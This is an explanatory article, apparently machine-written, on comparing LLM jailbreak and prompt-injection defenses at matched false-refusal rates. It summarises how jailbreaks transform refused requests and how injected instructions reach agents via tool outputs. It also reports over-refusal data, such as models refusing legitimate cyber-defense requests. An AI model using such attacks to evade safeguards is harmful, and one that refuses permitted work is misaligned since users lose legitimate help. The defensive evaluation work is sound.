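# Comparing language model jailbreak defenses at matched false-refusal rates

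## Jailbreak defenses, false refusals and operating points

A jailbreak is a prompt that leads a language model to produce harmful content its developer trained it to refuse. Almost all defenses against jailbreaks also refuse some harmless requests, which makes the defenses hard to compare. A defense that lets through fewer attacks than another may be better at telling attacks from ordinary requests, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Evaluators can separate the two explanations by setting both defenses to refuse the same share of harmless requests before counting the attacks that succeed.

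*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes how a jailbreak works. The attacker starts with a harmful request that the model refuses when asked plainly. The attacker then transforms it, for instance by wrapping it in a role-play or spreading it over several turns of conversation, and sends the result to the model. A judge, often another language model, decides whether the answer fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge uses the original because the transformed version can look entirely different.

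### The main kinds of defense

A guard is a classifier that works alongside the model. An input guard scores the request before the model receives it, and an output guard scores the answer before the user sees it. If either guard flags something, the system sends a stock refusal instead of the answer. One crude guard is a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is as ordinary language. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, point out that it helps only against attacks that append unreadable strings to a prompt. Other guards are themselves language models, such as Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned to classify content as safe or unsafe.

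An activation probe is a guard that classifies a prompt using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt, instead of the text itself. Activations carry information about what kind of request the model is handling. The probe in Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, is a simple linear classifier. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results into one score per prompt, and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Bosco and Srinivasan trained it on pairs of harmful and benign prompts, and wrapped both kinds in jailbreak templates so that the probe could not learn to react to the templates alone.

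Prompt-based defenses change the model's instructions but not the model itself. Self-Reminder, for example, adds safety instructions to the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. This takes very little effort, but the effect depends heavily on the model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) reports that over-refusal caused by Self-Reminder and a similar defense, PriorityGoal, varied widely across models and datasets, so knowing which defense is in use is not enough to predict how often a model will refuse.

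Developers can also train the model to resist jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues list Constitutional AI, Safe-RLHF and CircuitBreaker among these methods, and find that fine-tuning dominates the research on defenses. Fine-tuning adds little computation when the model runs, but each new model needs its own training. A smaller group of methods intervenes while the model is writing, for instance by steering its word choices toward safe continuations.

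The most important difference between defenses for this comparison is whether they have an adjustable threshold. A guard produces a score, and an operator can move the threshold to make the guard stricter or laxer. A system prompt or a finished training run has no such setting, so an evaluator cannot easily adjust it to reach a chosen false-refusal rate.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

In this example with invented numbers, a guard scores every request from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more suspicious requests. An evaluator runs it on 1,000 benign requests and 100 attacks, and counts the requests it flags at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8.

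| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign requests flagged, of 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Attacks flagged, of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | 5% | 1% |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | 90% | 60% |
| Flag rate, over all 1,100 requests | 12.7% | 6.4% |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the guard flags. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attack items that it flags. An operating point is the pair of error rates that a defense has at a particular setting. At a threshold of 0.5, this guard wrongly flags 5% of benign requests and misses 10% of attacks. At 0.8, it wrongly flags 1% and misses 40%. The guard's scores and its ability to tell attacks from benign requests are the same at both thresholds.

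The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the guard flags, correctly or not. Operators like it because they can measure it on live traffic without labelling anything, but it depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the same guard, at a threshold of 0.8, handles a million requests, of which only 100 are attacks. It flags 60 attacks and 9,999 benign requests, so the flag rate falls to about 1% even though the FPR and TPR haven't changed. Nearly all of these flags are mistakes, so even a low FPR can be a problem when attacks are rare.

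These rates describe the guard, but users and attackers interact with the whole system, for which two other rates matter. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer from the system. The false refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the system refuses or blocks, whichever component does it.

Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak against a guarded model as successful only if the guard lets it pass and the model still produces harmful content, so an attack that the guard misses can still fail. At 0.8, the guard in the table passes 40 of 100 attacks. If the model refuses 25 of those and answers the other 15 harmfully, the ASR is 15%, not 40%. On benign requests, the model's refusals add to the guard's. The guard blocks 10 of 1,000 benign requests, and if the model then refuses 20 of the remaining 990, the false refusal rate is 3%, three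 times the guard's FPR.

When a guard screens requests to a model, the model itself can account for many of the refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, ran a text guard in front of two openly available models and sent each model 100 harmful requests, using two kinds of disguise. The guard blocked 28 to 30 of each hundred, and the models refused another 34 to 44. Crediting all those refusals to the guard would more than double its apparent contribution.

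An ASR is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that when p = 1%, the ASR for the same system is 1% after one attempt, about 60% after 90 and about 98% after 400. The judge's errors accumulate by the same formula. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the measured ASR would be about 60% after 90 attempts even if the system never gave a harmful answer.

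Using the same judge for every system doesn't help much either, since it can err in different directions on different systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which one judge underestimates the expected ASR of one system, at 0.46, and overestimates that of another, at 0.60. Attacks that use nonsense strings are a likely source of such errors, because they can make the model ramble, and commonly used judges sometimes count the rambling as a success. Reports should therefore state the judge and the number of tries next to each ASR.

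False refusals are easier to count, but the count also depends on how evaluators define them. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* includes partial refusals, where the model answers some of a safe request and declines the rest. An evaluator who counts only flat refusals will find fewer false refusals in the same answers.

False refusals often affect people doing legitimate work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defense competition, where every request came from someone defending a system. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. The rate ranged from 6.6% for an open-source model to 19.5% for a safety-focused one. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "shell" 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests without them. Zhang and colleagues note that an adversary who cannot get a harmful answer out of a guarded system may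 still be able to make it refuse ordinary users.

### Why attack success alone ranks nothing

A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, the lowest possible, but it is useless because it refuses harmless requests too.

Some published configurations come close to refusing everything. Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of five models, two attacks and three defenses. On Google's Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of comparable benign requests. The test favored the defenses, because the evaluators gave them the plain request behind each disguised attack. A ranking by attack success rate alone would have put this configuration first. Xu and colleagues similarly note that a defense can score as robust by always returning safe-looking but empty answers. They count 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks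 and surveys that evaluate jailbreak attacks by success rate alone.

Comparing defenses only by false refusals can also be misleading. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* reports that, of the defenses tested, Self-Paraphrase refused the fewest safe prompts but was less effective at blocking unsafe ones.

The extreme case matters because any guard with a threshold can move toward it. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 30 more attacks in every hundred but wrongly flags 40 more requests per thousand. A developer could report this as a large gain in security, although the guard is no better at telling attacks from harmless requests. With a threshold below every score, it would catch all the attacks and block all the users.

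Evaluators should therefore fix a false-refusal budget, the highest false refusal rate or FPR they will allow, before looking at attack success. They should then set every defense to that budget on the same benign requests and compare attack success using the same attacks, judge and number of tries. Suppose a rival guard catches 75 attacks out of 100 at an FPR of 1%. It looks worse than the guard in the table, which catches 90 at a threshold of 0.5, but at a budget of 1% the rival is better, 75 against 60. How large the budget should be is a separate question. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses both 5% and 1%.

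In threshold calibration, the evaluator runs the guard on benign data and chooses a threshold that keeps the share of flagged requests within the budget. Probability calibration instead adjusts the scores so that they can be read as probabilities. For example, about 90% of requests with a score near 0.9 should be harmful. Threshold calibration depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer squared every score of the guard in the table, a threshold of 0.64 would flag the same requests that 0.8 flagged before, with the same FPR and TPR, but the scores would no longer mean the same thing as probabilities. A guard whose scores are accurate probabilities can still exceed a 1% budget at a threshold of 0.5. Two guards may also use the scale differently, so running both at 0.5 does not ensure that their FPRs match.

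### Where the rule comes from

The idea is much older than language models. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, observed that a test can reject a true hypothesis or accept a false one, just as a court can convict an innocent man or acquit a guilty one. They left the balance between these errors to the investigator, because which is worse depends on the consequences and cannot be settled mathematically. But they could use mathematics to find a rule that would reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times, while rejecting false ones sufficiently often.

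Mayo and Hand (2022) explain in *Statistical significance and its critics* that the tester first caps the probability of wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis, then looks for the test that minimizes the probability of failing to reject a false one. Engineers write this as an optimization problem. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* states it as maximizing P_D, the probability of detection, subject to P_F ≤ α, where P_F is the probability of a false alarm and α is a limit the designer chose beforehand.

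For jailbreak defenses, the hypothesis is that a request is benign. Wrongly rejecting it means flagging a harmless request, α is the highest false-refusal rate allowed, and P_D is the true positive rate (TPR). Operators seldom know how common attacks are, and this approach does not require it. It also fixes the error rate that is easier to measure in advance, since attackers change their methods in response to a defense while ordinary users mostly do not.

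Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test at a fixed false-alarm rate compares how likely the observation is under each hypothesis. That test requires knowing both distributions, and nobody knows the distribution of future jailbreaks. A guard's score only stands in for the ideal test, so comparing two guards at the same false-refusal rate can show which does better against the attacks tested, but not whether either is the best possible.

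Computer security researchers have long worked at low false-positive rates. The example that jailbreak researchers now cite most readily comes from privacy research on membership inference attacks, in which someone with access to a trained model tries to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. In this case the attacker runs the detector. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, objected to scoring these attacks by average accuracy. One simple attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier, it guessed right 60% of the time on balanced data. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members, and among the 1% of records about which it was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time, which is worse than chance.

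Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve of one rate against the other. *LeakBoost* (2026), a later paper on membership inference, describes the focus on low false-positive rates as the field's convention.

Similarly, malware researchers usually set a detector's threshold to a chosen FPR on held-out benign files, according to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026). The paper defines ASR as the share of detected malware that an adversary can alter to evade detection. It explains that matching FPRs does not make ASRs comparable, because two detectors with the same FPR detect different malware and their ASRs would be calculated over different files. The evaluators therefore attacked only malware that every detector caught at the chosen FPR.

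## How comparisons at a single operating point mislead

Here are invented results for two guards, A and B, each run at four thresholds.

| False-positive rate (FPR) | Attacks A catches | Attacks B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 85% |
| 2% | 80% | 92% |
| 8% | 95% | 94% |

Suppose A's developer publishes only its result at an FPR of 8%, and B's developer only its result at 0.5%. A reader who sees 95% for A and 85% for B would conclude that A is better by 10 points. But at those settings A flags 80 of every thousand harmless requests, while B flags 5. At a shared FPR of 0.5%, B leads by 25 points, so the reader has ranked the defenses in the wrong order even though both published figures are accurate.

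At a shared false-refusal rate of 8%, however, A leads by 1 point. The two curves cross somewhere between 2% and 8%, so the better guard depends on the rate an operator tolerates. B is the better choice at 2% or less, and A is very slightly preferable at 8%. Matching the guards at 8% would be fair but useless to a service that can tolerate only 0.5%, so evaluators need to match them at a rate somebody would actually run.

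Results at different FPRs can still rank two guards if one catches more attacks while flagging fewer harmless requests. Suppose guard C catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, and guard D catches 85% at 5%. Raising a guard's FPR by changing its threshold never makes it catch fewer attacks, so at 3% C catches at least 90% and D at most 85%. C is therefore better at every FPR from 1% to 5%, although D may be better outside that range. Unmatched results can't settle the ranking when the guard that catches more attacks also flags more harmless requests, as A does.

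### Default thresholds

Many guards come with a threshold of 0.5, which doesn't correspond to any particular FPR. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured how much this matters for detectors of prompt injection. In this attack, which is related to jailbreaking, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry. The detector screens the output of the agent's tools and drops anything it flags.

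Liu tested 15 detectors, along with two general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent doing office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present, which gave outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. The resulting test set had 585 benign and 432 injected outputs. These are the results for two of the detectors and both judges:

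| | FPR at threshold 0.5 | TPR at threshold 0.5 | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 20.0% | 58.6% | 0.5% |
| PIGuard | 20.0% | 73.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 6.7% | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 11.8% | 87.0% | 55.3% |

At the default threshold, PIGuard catches nearly three quarters of the injections and seems only a little worse than the Qwen judge. At an FPR of 1%, it catches almost nothing, and the gap between it and the judge grows from 4 points to 55. This happens because PIGuard gives some harmless outputs extremely high scores, such as 1.00 for a message confirming that a password had been updated. A threshold high enough to let such messages through also lets through nearly every attack.

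At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama judge catches 9.5 percentage points more of the harmful outputs than the Qwen judge, but it flags nearly twice as many benign ones. When each judge's threshold is set to flag 1% of benign outputs, the Llama judge no longer leads. This doesn't show that the Qwen judge is better, because the 95% interval for the Llama judge's catch rate runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. The interval is wide because 1% of the 585 benign outputs is only about six, so a few benign outputs with high scores determine the threshold.

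Default thresholds can also make a change look better than it is. AgentDojo presents tool outputs as labelled fields. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's FPR at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. But at an FPR of 1%, the change raised detection only from 2.1% to 3.0%. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a tag describing where its input came from. Using the specific tag for tool outputs instead of a generic one lowered its default FPR on clean AgentDojo outputs from 28.6% to 10.6%, but also lowered its detection rate at 1% FPR from 30.3% to 20.1%.

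The same threshold can be strict on one dataset and lax on another. On BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code answers, PIGuard at a threshold of 0.5 flagged 0.2% of benign items, a hundredth of its rate on AgentDojo, and caught 92.6% of attacks. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None of the attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were among them, but the test attacks came from the same generator and were embedded in the same kinds of text.

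In Liu's comparison, detector rankings varied by benchmark even at a matched FPR. At a 1% FPR, PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, with 95.1%, and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Prismor caught 72.2% of injections on AgentDojo and 15.2% on τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. However, Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, led on both agent benchmarks, with 82.2% and 100%. Matching the FPR removes one source of error, but the results still depend on the choice of attacks and benign data.

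Liu chose each 1% threshold on the same benign outputs used to report the results, which favors the detectors. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would do better. PIGuard's 2.1% is therefore an optimistic estimate.

### Thresholds that optimize a summary score

Developers often choose the threshold that maximizes F1 instead of accepting 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) reports results for a detector called Gate at both thresholds, on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks.

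| | F1 | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that maximizes F1 | 98.7% | 98.9% | 4.2% |
| Threshold that maximizes F1 with FPR capped at 1% | 97.4% | 95.4% | 1.0% |

The uncapped threshold has a higher F1 score, but it also wrongly flags four times as many harmless prompts. The extra false positives have little effect on F1 because the score depends on how common attacks are in the test data. Judging from the published figures, about 73% of these samples were attacks, and with so few benign samples, false positives barely lower precision.

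Suppose instead that attacks made up 1% of traffic, with the same recall and FPR at each threshold. Precision would be about 19% at the uncapped threshold and 49% at the capped one. The capped threshold would now have a much higher F1, about 65% versus 32%. Two developers who maximize F1 for identical guards can therefore end up at very different FPRs if their test sets contain different shares of attacks.

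The Youden index is TPR minus FPR, so unlike F1 it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. But it gives a percentage point of attacks caught the same weight as a percentage point of harmless requests blocked. On a service where attacks are rare, a point of FPR affects far more people than a point of TPR. Maximizing the index also gives each guard a different FPR. Among the four settings in the opening table, it would put A at 8% (95 − 8 = 87) and B at 2% (92 − 2 = 90). Comparing only detection rates at those settings would show A ahead by 3 points.

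In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) used the Youden index to set a threshold for each of three guards they had trained to recognize toxic text. They tested each guard on 100 harmful and 100 benign items. They also tried a "pessimistic" threshold for each guard, set at the lowest score that any harmful test item received, so the guard catches every harmful item in the test set. The FPRs below follow from their precision and recall figures.

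| Guard built on | Youden: TPR | Youden: FPR | Zero-miss: TPR | Zero-miss: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 6% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 25% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 3% | 100% | 3% |

At their Youden thresholds, the BERT and GPT-2 guards look equally good at catching toxic text, but the GPT-2 guard flags four times as many benign items. At the zero-miss thresholds, all three guards have perfect recall, so they look equal by recall, but one blocks 3% of harmless text and another blocks 83%.

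A zero-miss threshold depends entirely on the harmful item with the lowest guard score, so one odd or mislabelled example can lower the threshold and raise the FPR. The threshold also guarantees zero misses only on the items used to set it. Kezins and colleagues had a further set of known harmful prompts, and all three guards scored some of them between 0.002 and 0.070, well below even the pessimistic thresholds of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.80.

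The choice of threshold also changed how the three guards ranked on one of the paper's safety measures. Kezins and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the guards' internal representations of harmful prompts and calculated the share of the fitted distribution that would score above the threshold, which they call certified coverage. At the Youden thresholds, coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. At the zero-miss thresholds, it was 100% for BERT, 98% for GPT-2 and still 80% for Llama. BERT went from last to first because its threshold fell from 0.48 to 0.13, which also raised its FPR from 6% to 59%. Coverage, like detection rates, therefore needs to be compared at a matched FPR.

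### Defenses run at their authors' own settings

Mismatched false-refusal rates are harder to spot when a paper compares several kinds of defense, each with the settings its authors supplied. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška et al., 2026) tested a defense that inserts punctuation at learned positions in the user's prompt to break up jailbreaks. It compared this defense with Llama Guard and two others on 33 open models and 22 attacks. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 10 for how fully it complied. A good defense gets low scores on malicious prompts and high scores on 1,120 harmless questions from Quora.

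Llama Guard had by far the best (lowest) score on malicious prompts, 1.30 against 4.48 for AlcaTRAz and 6.65 with no defense. But it also lowered the average on harmless questions from 8.62 to 1.10, so hardly any of them got a useful answer, while AlcaTRAz scored 8.35. Reš and colleagues noticed this problem and ranked the defenses by the improvement on malicious prompts plus the change on harmless ones. On these averages, the totals are −2.2 for Llama Guard and 1.9 for AlcaTRAz.

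This is better than ranking by attack success, but it still compares each defense at only one setting. Adding the two changes with equal weight is arbitrary, as it is in the Youden index. The total also can't show how Llama Guard would have done at a sensible threshold, and there are reasons to think that this setup was unusual. Goehausen and Sousa list published results for a later version, Llama Guard 3, which wrongly flagged 4.8% of one set of benign prompts and 0.3% of another. The versions and prompts differ, so these figures can't replace the Quora result, but a guard that blocks nearly every ordinary question is probably not working as intended. Reš and colleagues say that the result may depend on thresholds and implementation, and they don't generalize it beyond their setup. The experiment supports the claim that AlcaTRAz preserved ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about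 whether AlcaTRAz or Llama Guard is better at a shared false-refusal rate.

Some comparisons omit the false refusal rate. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared four defenses on two models and named self-reminder prompting the most effective. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 50% without a defense and 10% with self-reminder prompting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding rates were 45% and 5%. They did not measure how often it made the models refuse harmless requests, although over-refusal under the same defense varied widely between models in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*.

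For the other three defenses, Niloy and Rahaman report an FPR of 0%, measured on 10 benign prompts. A defense that wrongly blocked a quarter of all harmless requests would still have about a 6% chance of blocking none of the 10, so this result can't establish that the defenses have similar FPRs. The attack rates are also based on a small sample, 20 prompts per model, and Niloy and Rahaman call the defense results provisional because the rule-based judge that scored them had known defects.

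Researchers have reported attack success and refusal rates together for some time. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how quickly developers could adapt a guarded model after seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak. They tested five methods on three models: writing text-matching rules, fine-tuning the guard, training a small classifier on numerical representations of prompts, showing the guard similar examples, and adding a protective suffix to the user's prompt. They plotted attack success rates alongside each system's refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real user queries to ChatGPT, filtered to remove inappropriate content. Readers could therefore see whether a method that blocked more attacks also refused more ordinary queries.

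Peng and colleagues compared the defenses side by side, mostly without matching their false-refusal rates. They describe calibrating only the fine-tuned guard. They set its threshold so that the system would refuse as often as it had before fine-tuning, but they did this on the training data, so refusals on the WildChat test still rose slightly. They could have calibrated the small classifier's score in the same way. Instead, they gave benign queries five times the weight of jailbreaks during training, which makes a classifier more lenient but doesn't hold its refusal rate to a chosen value.

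The paper's main conclusion still holds. After one example of each attack strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut attack success by an average of 99.6% on attacks of the same kind and 93.6% on altered versions. It had the largest reduction in attack success and the smallest rise in refusals, so, like guard C, it ranks first without any matching of refusal rates. The order of the other four methods is less certain. Peng and colleagues also plotted the fine-tuned guard's attack success across a range of refusal rates, which is more informative than any single point. However, the guard's new training data included WildChat queries, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of its low refusal rate may come from adapting to that dataset.

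### Matching a competitor's published rate

An evaluator often can't rerun a competitor's guard and has only its published detection rate and false-positive rate (FPR). For each dataset on which a competitor has published both figures, Goehausen and Sousa set the threshold of their own guard, Gate, to match the competitor's FPR, then compare the two guards on the dataset's main metric.

Matching false-positive rates (FPRs) can change a comparison considerably. ILION-Bench is a dataset of role-playing prompts that ILION's developers made, and ILION is a rival detector to Gate. At Gate's general threshold, which keeps its FPR at 1% over all the datasets together, Gate has an F1 of 74.6% on ILION-Bench, against ILION's 85.2%. ILION's published FPR is 7.9%. Loosening Gate's threshold to match that rate raises its F1 to 83.6%, still 1.6 points behind ILION, so most of the original gap came from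 the difference in operating points.

Goehausen and Sousa choose the matching threshold on the same rows they use to score Gate, a flaw they admit and call double-dipping. On the BIPIA dataset, for example, Gate's F1 is 80.2% at its general threshold, behind the best competitor's 88.0%. At the matched FPR of 0.0%, Gate's F1 rises to 91.9%, ahead of the competitor, because a looser threshold catches more attacks while still flagging no benign rows. But the dataset has only 125 samples, and Goehausen and Sousa could only know how far to loosen the threshold by looking at the test scores. Someone who had to set the threshold beforehand would probably have chosen a different one and either caught fewer attacks or flagged some benign prompts.

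Goehausen and Sousa resample the rows to get an interval around Gate's score. Where they choose the threshold again on each resample, the interval also reflects the uncertainty in that choice. If a competitor's score falls inside the interval, they call the difference noise and don't claim a win.

Both authors give email addresses at Constellation Network and address parts of the report to Gate's customers, so they have an interest in how Gate ranks. Some of their choices also favor Gate. In the main comparison with the best competitors, they include a matched result only if matching improves Gate's score. The abstract describes matching for every external comparison, but they match false-positive rates (FPRs) on only two of the seven datasets where they compare Gate with Lakera Guard, a commercial rival. On three others, Lakera Guard's FPR is unknown, and they run Gate at a 1% FPR instead.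 Gate leads by 30 points on one of these, but that lead might shrink a great deal if Lakera Guard was running at a much lower FPR. On the last two, the metric is the FPR itself, so matching it would leave nothing to compare.

Matching can't correct for training data either. Goehausen and Sousa used cross-validation, training Gate on four fifths of the combined benchmark data and testing it on the remaining fifth, five times over. So Gate had usually seen other examples from each benchmark, while its competitors may not have. Liu's results for PIGuard show that this can be a very large advantage.

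Still, they disclose all of these choices, so a reader can discount the results accordingly. The basic method is sound. If the competitor's operating point is fixed, the evaluator should adjust the other guard's threshold to match the competitor's false-refusal rate, choose that threshold on separate data, and report the result whichever guard it favors.

### When default settings are the right comparison

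A reasonable objection is that most people will run a guard at its default threshold. Few teams have labelled benign data to tune a threshold on, so a result at an FPR of 1% describes a configuration they won't use. A guard with a bad default is a bad product, and perhaps the comparison should reflect that.

Liu's results imply that if a single flagged output stops the agent's task, PIGuard at its default threshold would stop 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present, and ProtectAI v2 would stop 69.1%. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 would stop none. A team that plans to install one of these detectors without adjusting it needs these numbers, and a table of detection rates at 1% FPR doesn't contain them.

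A comparison at default settings needs both error rates to be useful. PIGuard's default detection rate of 73.1%, reported without its false-positive rate (FPR), makes the detector look worth installing. The rates also need to come from data like the user's own, since PIGuard's default FPR was 0.2% on one benchmark and 20.0% on another. Some products have no single default. Lakera advertises an FPR as low as 0.1–0.2%, but according to Goehausen and Sousa, that figure comes from an internal benchmark with calibration adjusted for each customer.

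A comparison at default settings is appropriate when the question is how a particular product will behave as installed, for instance in an audit of a live service or a purchase by a team that won't tune it. It is the wrong way to decide which guard better separates attacks from harmless requests, or which would better serve an operator who can change the threshold. A research paper that claims a better detection method is nearly always making one of these last two claims. If a provider hides the threshold, outsiders can measure that guard only at its default, but they can still set every adjustable rival to the same false-positive rate.

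## Setting a threshold to meet a false-refusal budget

Before an evaluator can match two guards' false-refusal rates, someone has to decide how many harmless requests a service may refuse. That depends mainly on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 1 in 10,000 of them is an attack, and its guard has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90%. The guard catches 900 of the 1,000 daily attacks. The table shows how many harmless requests it also flags at different false-positive rates (FPRs), if the TPR stays the same.

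| FPR | Harmless requests flagged per day | Attacks caught per day | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 900 | 15.3% |
| 0.009% | 900 | 900 | 50% |

The last column is the guard's precision. If π is the share of requests that are attacks, precision is π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR). When π is this small, raising the TPR hardly improves precision. Even a guard that caught all 1,000 attacks at an FPR of 1% would have a precision of only 1%. Lowering the FPR improves it a great deal, although a real guard would also catch fewer attacks at the stricter threshold.

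The acceptable FPR depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag goes to a human reviewer who spends a minute on it, an FPR of 1% would keep more than 200 people busy full time. If each flag triggers a stock refusal, false flags block users' harmless requests. Someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get at least one false refusal on about 18% of days at an FPR of 1%, and on about 1% of days at 0.05%. These figures assume that false flags are spread randomly across users, but some groups, such as security staff, get far more of them.

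A service can also set several budgets. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a phishing email filter that ties harsher actions to smaller budgets. The filter aims to subject at most 10% of legitimate emails to analyst review or a harsher action, at most 1% to specialist review or a harsher action, and at most 0.5% to automatic blocking.

### Weighting the two errors instead

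Instead of setting a false-refusal budget, an operator can assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted total of errors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

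Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimizes a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for the FPR on ordinary requests unrelated to security, 5 for the share of attacks the probe misses, and 2 for the FPR on harmless security questions that look like attacks. The last weight is low because they consider occasional false flags on such questions acceptable. The data they used to set thresholds contained only ordinary requests and attacks, so in practice only the weights of 50 and 5 affected the choice. At the best threshold, flagging more requests would catch fewer than ten additional percentage points of attacks for each point added to the FPR.

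A weight ten times as high may sound as if it strongly favors ordinary users. But if 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, a point of FPR affects 9,999 times as many requests as a point of missed attacks. Weighting it only ten times as heavily implies that one missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 false flags. That may well be right for cyberattacks, but it is a judgment about costs, and the result is sensitive to it. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1 and raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. These are the results for the probe they selected for further work:

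| Weight on missed attacks | Ordinary requests flagged | Plain attacks missed | Attacks missed after a model rewrote them as narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 16.7% | 69.6% |

The weights also affect how the defenses rank. Kramár and colleagues used the same weighted average to rank their probes alongside Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first when missed attacks had a weight of 5 and eighth when they had a weight of 1. Its answers were identical in both cases because it gives a verdict without a threshold.

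Minimizing weighted error also leaves the probes at different FPRs, from 0.1% to 1.9% on ordinary requests with the weight of 5, so their detection rates can't be compared directly. Weighting errors suits a single operator who knows how much each kind of error matters. A false-refusal budget suits a published comparison better, because readers can use the result even if they would weight the errors differently.

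Kramár and colleagues tried a metric with hard cutoffs on the false-positive rate, but dropped it because its sudden jumps were confusing. A probe at 0.99% would pass a 1% limit and one at 1.01% would fail, even if the difference was due to chance. This is less of a problem if the evaluator adjusts every detector's threshold to meet the budget, instead of marking them as passing or failing at thresholds chosen some other way.

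### From a budget to a threshold

The usual procedure takes the threshold straight from the scores of harmless requests:

1. Collect a pool of n benign requests that nobody used to train the guard, and fix everything that affects its scores, including the guard's version, its instructions and the way it formats or shortens text.
2. Score every request in the pool and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
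3. Multiply n by the budget and round down. The result, k, is the number of requests in the pool that the guard may flag.
4. Set the threshold at the (k + 1)th-highest score, and flag only requests that score strictly above it.
5. Freeze the threshold and measure the realized FPR on fresh benign requests.
6. Run the attacks.

With 10,000 benign prompts and a budget of 1%, the guard may flag k = 100 prompts. The threshold is the 101st-highest score, and the guard flags the 100 prompts that score above it. This threshold is the empirical 99% quantile of the benign scores, or in general the (1 − budget) quantile.

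The word "strictly" matters when several prompts have the same score. Suppose the top 80 of the 10,000 prompts score 0.95 and the next 60 score 0.90. The 101st-highest score is then 0.90. A guard that flags only scores above 0.90 flags 80 prompts, or 0.8%, which is within the 1% budget. A guard that flags scores of 0.90 or more flags 140, or 1.4%. Under the strict rule, ties can make the guard flag fewer prompts in the pool than the budget allows, but never more.

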